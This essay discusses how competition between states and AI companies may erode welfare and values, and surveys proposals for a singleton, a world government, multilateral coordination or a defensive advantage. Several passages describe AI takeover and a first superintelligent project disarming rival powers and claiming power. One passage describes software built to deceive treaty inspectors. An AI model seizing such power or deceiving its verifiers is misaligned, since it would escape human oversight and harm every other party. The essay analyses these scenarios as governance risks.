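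Suppose two states start with equal wealth, and one grows one percentage point a year more slowly because it protects friendship and art. By the share equation, that state will hold 27% of their combined wealth after a century and 12% after two. If software minds made both economies grow a hundred times faster, and the gap between their growth rates widened in proportion, the same declines would take one year and two years.

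Bostrom points out that a protective state may scale back its eudaemonic policies in advance if it expects to lose ground. Competition could therefore change how every state behaves before it eliminates any of them.

### What competition between states rewards

A state with a shrinking share of world wealth risks being coerced by stronger states, even if it is still rich and its citizens do not mind the decline. In *Conflict and the Evolution of Societies*, Levine and Modica model societies that expand through conflict, and find that in the long run this favours institutions that maximise "free resources". These are the output left after a society has paid for subsistence, incentives to work, and other claims such as transfer payments and elite consumption.

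Suppose one society produces 100 units and spends 40 on subsistence, 30 on incentives and 20 on pensions and concerts, which leaves 10 for expansion. A poorer society produces 80 and spends 40 on subsistence, 15 on incentives and 5 on its elite, which leaves 20, twice as much. Competition in the model therefore works against spending on pensions and concerts. It also works against greedy elites, and it does not favour the crowded, starving world that Malthus expected.

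Researchers debated how far such pressure goes at a workshop in July 2025. Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, presented joint work with Dafoe on the history of "welfare erosion". Schaeffer (2025) recorded their argument in *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*. They argued that a society's institutions affect both how well its people live and how well it competes, so competition selects among institutions. If competition is fierce enough, a technology that seems harmless can make people worse off by giving an advantage to institutions that limit their welfare.

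Schaeffer could not tell whether the talk was "full of platitudes" or clearly wrong. The steps seem hard to deny, but they don't show how often the pressure is strong enough to matter or in which direction it pushes. David Duvenaud, one of the workshop's organisers, gave interviewer Rob Wiblin an account of liberal democracy much like Dafoe's, in which competition helps citizens only while states need them.

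The next speaker, Liam Patell of the Centre for the Governance of AI, disagreed with MacInnes. According to *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, Patell used evolutionary game theory to argue that if there are only two states, there is an equilibrium in which they maintain their citizens' welfare. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* gives having only two states as one example of the conditions under which this can happen.

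A textbook repeated game, separate from Patell's model, shows why the number of states might matter. Each year, two states choose whether to protect welfare or cut it to gain an advantage. Each gets 3 if both protect and 1 if both cut. If only one cuts, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Suppose each state protects welfare until the other cuts it, and then cuts for good. A state that cuts first gains 1 this year and loses 2 in every later year. Neither will cut first if it cares about next year at least a third as much as this year.

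With 50 states, it would be harder to see which had cut welfare first, and a state that retaliated with its own cuts would also hurt neighbours that had kept to the arrangement. Willis and colleagues found something similar among AI agents, which did much worse in groups of 64 than in groups of four.

Even with two states, the same game has another equilibrium in which both cut welfare from the start, so the existence of a good equilibrium does not show that states will reach it. The threat of later retaliation also does not deter a state if a single cut wins the whole contest, as it might if the first state to build superintelligent AI could then disarm its rival. Patell's result is a good argument against the view that competition must reduce welfare, but MacInnes and Dafoe claim only that it sometimes does.

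### AI companies under the same pressure

The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two "barely controlled" AI races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the United States and China. He thinks only money and physical limits constrain either race.

In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development if its safety measures fell behind. It said that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe if others went ahead without strong protections. The least careful developers would then set the pace, and the careful ones would no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier. The Next Web reported in November 2026 that the organisers of a statement calling Anthropic unsafe had cited this decision.

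This looks like the anticipation that Bostrom describes. No rival had driven Anthropic out of business for pausing, but the company expected that if it paused alone, it would lose influence and achieve little. But a company that only wanted to keep earning money could give the same explanation, and outsiders can't easily tell the difference. The case is also about caution, only one of the things people might lose to competition. The case fits Dafoe's version of value erosion, since nobody was replaced.

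A company that will not pause alone can still support a law that makes everyone pause. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, proposed requiring risk assessments and outside testing, placing evaluators inside the companies, and letting the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

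Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that leading companies want rules that protect them from competitors. The charge deserves to be taken seriously, since a rule that slows everyone down tends to keep the leaders in front, and large companies can afford evaluators more easily than small ones. But the plan is aimed at the leading companies and would let the government stop their training runs too. Company heads could also sincerely want a rule that benefits them.

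The design of the rule probably matters more than their motives. With a fixed waiting period, nobody has to pick a winner or readjust the rule. Officials may need the power to block training they consider risky, but that power gives every company a reason to seek their favor, as would adjustable taxes on different kinds of minds.

An American law would also bind only developers within reach of American courts. If a foreign rival were three months behind, a 90-day wait could use up an American developer's whole lead. A government can impose the same rule on all the companies under it, but no higher authority can do that to the United States and China, and Ferguson sees little sign of an arms control agreement on AI between the two.

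Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that both sides have good reason to want an agreement. People favour a race because they think that superintelligent AI would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. But a rival with the same beliefs might go to war before it lost the race, and a hurried developer might lose control of its own system. If Katzke and Futerman are right, everyone would rather avoid this race, and agreement should be easier than it would be with locusts.

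### Why Bostrom turns to a singleton

Bostrom concludes that only a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution. A singleton has no external competitors, so it can produce less than it might without being selected against. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) says it must be able to prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, and to control major features of its domain, such as taxes and the allocation of territory.

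By this definition, a government of the whole Earth would not count as a singleton if there were independent space colonies or alien civilisations within reach. Bostrom's examples of singletons include a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a stable alliance of leading powers and a superintelligent machine, so a singleton does not have to be a government. If all advanced cultures came to share the same basic values, they would count too.

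A moral code could enforce itself if its followers treated each other better than they treated outsiders. If followers made up 90% of all traders and dealt only with each other, an outsider would lose 90% of its possible customers and might well join for selfish reasons. This would work only if followers could tell who was complying.

Bostrom thinks a singleton could be quite minimal. A superintelligent machine might enforce a few background conditions and be "virtually undetectable" in everyday life. It could permit experiments with new ways of living, because it could still step in later if one threatened its constitution.

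The singleton would still have more than a minimal task, because it would have to stop every internal group from becoming strong enough to overturn the constitution. Bostrom expects this to require something like the taxes and bans on types of minds that he proposes. The inhabitants might rarely notice the singleton, but only because it had enough power to win any conflict with them.

Distance makes the rules harder to enforce. Bostrom suggests that every colonist sent into space could have a fundamental desire to obey the basic laws and to pass that desire on to its descendants. A singleton could postpone colonisation until it had the technology to guarantee this. The law would then depend more on the colonists' values than on police, so it would be only as stable as those values.

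Bostrom also considers whether eudaemonic agents could survive a war against more efficient rivals. He thinks they might, because advanced minds could bind themselves permanently to an alliance, and rival alliances would bargain for the eudaemonic agents' support. Those who joined the winning side could then be safe forever. But the winning alliance would itself be a singleton, and he thinks it would be better to create one without a war.

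### Three ways to stop the competition

Assadi lists three conditions, any of which might let humanity choose its future: a world government, strong multilateral coordination or a strong defensive advantage. The first two overlap with Bostrom's broad idea of a singleton, which includes stable alliances and shared codes. A strong defensive advantage is different because it would let each group ignore its competitors without anyone being in charge.

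A world government might form gradually, as governments consent to hand over power. Assadi notes that very different countries already have similar rules on human cloning, and that the International Atomic Energy Agency can withhold help with nuclear power from countries that try to build weapons. Bodies like the agency would become a world government if they could impose their decisions by force. A new ideology might also unite the world unexpectedly. In the year 600, someone predicting who would rule the Middle East would probably have considered the Persian and Byzantine empires and missed the rise of Islam.

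In *Why a World State Is Inevitable*, Wendt (2003) argues that the struggle of people and groups for recognition, together with the tendency of war between independent states to become more destructive, will eventually produce a world state. Assadi is more cautious because no state has ever ruled the whole world, and even one that lasted a million years might collapse with most of the future still to come.

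Conquest is the other route. Assadi says the Industrial Revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%. By the share equation, the same relative advantage would raise a country's share from 15% to roughly 75%, and Assadi imagines a larger jump, to 95%. Even a 95% share might not be enough against nuclear weapons. North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's output but far more than a twentieth of its influence. A reliable missile defence could therefore matter more than growth.

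Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how AI could provide both. If the first project to build human-level AI used it to reach superintelligence quickly enough, it might automate nearly the whole economy, disarm other powers without bloodshed and claim the resources of space. It could then choose whether to share power. Forethought does not know how fast or concentrated such progress would be, but thinks nobody can rule this scenario out.

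**Multilateral coordination** would need no central power. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, agreed to limit licences and divided their waters into numbered spots. They drew lots for starting spots and moved along one spot each day, so everybody had a turn at the best ones. The fishers monitored and enforced the system themselves. As an example among states, Assadi cites the successful campaign against chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

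Agreements about competition itself would be harder to keep. If two countries agree to divide a territory 60 to 40 because the stronger would probably win a war, the stronger may use its 60% to demand the rest. Assadi suggests that states could pay large deposits that they would lose if they cheated, or that rivals could jointly build robots to enforce a treaty.

Joint engineering has its own risks. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants had to write innocent-looking software that would cheat during inspections of dismantled nuclear warheads. The winning program could make an object with very little fissile material pass as a warhead. Some people expect advanced AIs to avoid such problems by showing each other their code, but Assadi doubts this. If those AIs are neural networks, they may learn little more from each other's code than we learn from a brain scan.

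Growing wealth might also make people less eager to fight, because an extra dollar matters less to the rich. Assadi warns that this is a fact about modern human psychology and could change. Blume and Easley's results give some reason for concern, since a growing economy tends to favour agents whose wants grow with their wealth.

**Defensive advantage** protected some foragers from farmers for thousands of years. The Andaman Islanders in the Indian Ocean kept their way of life because farming peoples lacked the ships to reach them. Defence may also be easy between settled star systems, and in tens of billions of years the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from each other completely. Groups with unusual values could compete hard until they were safe and then live as they liked, as in Shulman's scenario. Assadi is unsure that people would give up present consumption for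 benefits so far in the future.

### A lower bound on the risk

If an evolutionary future is certain when all three conditions are absent, its probability must be at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

Assadi gives no estimates. The table shows what different beliefs would imply.

| No world government | No strong coordination | No defensive advantage | Lower bound |
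|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 12% |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8% |

An estimate below 1% requires about 80% confidence at every step that the condition would hold, even after the earlier ones had failed. Staying that confident after a failure is demanding, because a world that could not form a government would probably also find it hard to coordinate in other ways. The second and third chances of failure should therefore often be higher than they would be on their own.

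The result is a lower bound because a world government could exist and still fail to control competition. Assadi also adjusts for the chance that extinction or an AI takeover comes first. If that chance is 20%, the 12% in the first row becomes 9.6%.

The assumption of certainty is the weakest part of the calculation. If Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption is close to true, patient agents with ordinary human values could keep up even without any of the three conditions, and competition might not push the world far from what they wanted. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance of this would count only 6% from the first row. Some evolutionary futures might also be good, so the chance of value erosion is lower still. The calculation is most useful for showing how confident someone must be to dismiss the problem.

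### If the power that stops competition goes bad

A single state can ruin itself without ruining the world because, as Bostrom points out, rivals may overtake it, its people may emigrate, and successful societies elsewhere may inspire reform. A bad singleton would remove all these protections. Creating a singleton would reduce some risks, but he warns that it could increase the danger of a permanent, global oppressive regime.

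Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, fears that a totalitarian state with no rivals would be especially stable, because it could stagnate without falling behind. Its leaders would also find it easier to follow the rule "Avoid all change" than to work out which changes threatened them. Hanson similarly worries that a world government would slowly rot, as old organisations and software systems often do.

Some historical evidence supports the concern about stagnation. *Technological Change and the International System* examines two centuries of data and finds that countries adopt new technology faster when power is less concentrated among states, partly because leaders fear attack or coercion. No world government has ever existed, so these data can't show how one would behave, but they suggest that competition between states has produced some benefits that a singleton would have to provide in another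 way. Bostrom thinks a good singleton might deliberately maintain a variety of societies within it.

Avoiding a strong state would not make people safe. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025) argues that free societies depend on a balance between what the state can do and what individuals are free to do. Advanced AI could upset that balance in either direction, by giving governments much better surveillance and control, or by weakening their legitimacy until they can no longer govern.

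Forethought suggests several safeguards in case the first project to build human-level AI turns into a world government. It prefers a coalition of democratic governments to a private company or a single state, because other members could resist if one became authoritarian. It also suggests that the first arrangement expire after a set number of years, so that people could design a better one when they know more. It recommends giving outsiders large benefits and credible promises about their sovereignty, partly so that they have less reason to sabotage the project.

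Forethought would also fix each country's voting power in advance. If votes followed population, whichever country copied digital citizens fastest could take over, and selection would continue inside the body that was supposed to control it. But Forethought acknowledges that fixed votes could eventually bear little relation to each country's population.

These safeguards seem sensible, but they would probably be hardest to agree on during the race that made them necessary. Assadi thinks promoting multilateral coordination may be more promising than promoting a world government. He also doubts how much anyone can do, because if competition shapes history more than choice does, deliberate efforts to stop it may fail too.

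### Worldwide peace with local choices

A more limited arrangement would enforce only one rule worldwide, the ban on conquest, and leave each state to decide which ways of life to protect. The ban would protect states from conquest, much as technology that strongly favoured defence would. The protective state in the earlier example would still own only 12% of the combined wealth after two centuries, but it would be rich, and its neighbour could not seize its wealth.

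The arrangement would also limit the damage from bad choices about values, since other states could choose differently. It would not need officials to classify minds worldwide. Bostrom would probably consider it inadequate, because most resources could still end up with agents that had no use for friendship or art. States would need a separate agreement about unowned resources, or the fastest-growing states would claim most of those resources. Investors could also move their money out of protective states, which would make the policies more costly than the example assumes.

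Enforcement might be the hardest part. The ban's enforcer would need to be able to stop the strongest state, which would keep getting stronger. If every member paid the same percentage of its wealth, the enforcer's budget would grow as the members got richer. But after two centuries, the faster-growing state in the example would be paying 88% of that budget, and the state that needed protection would be paying the rest.
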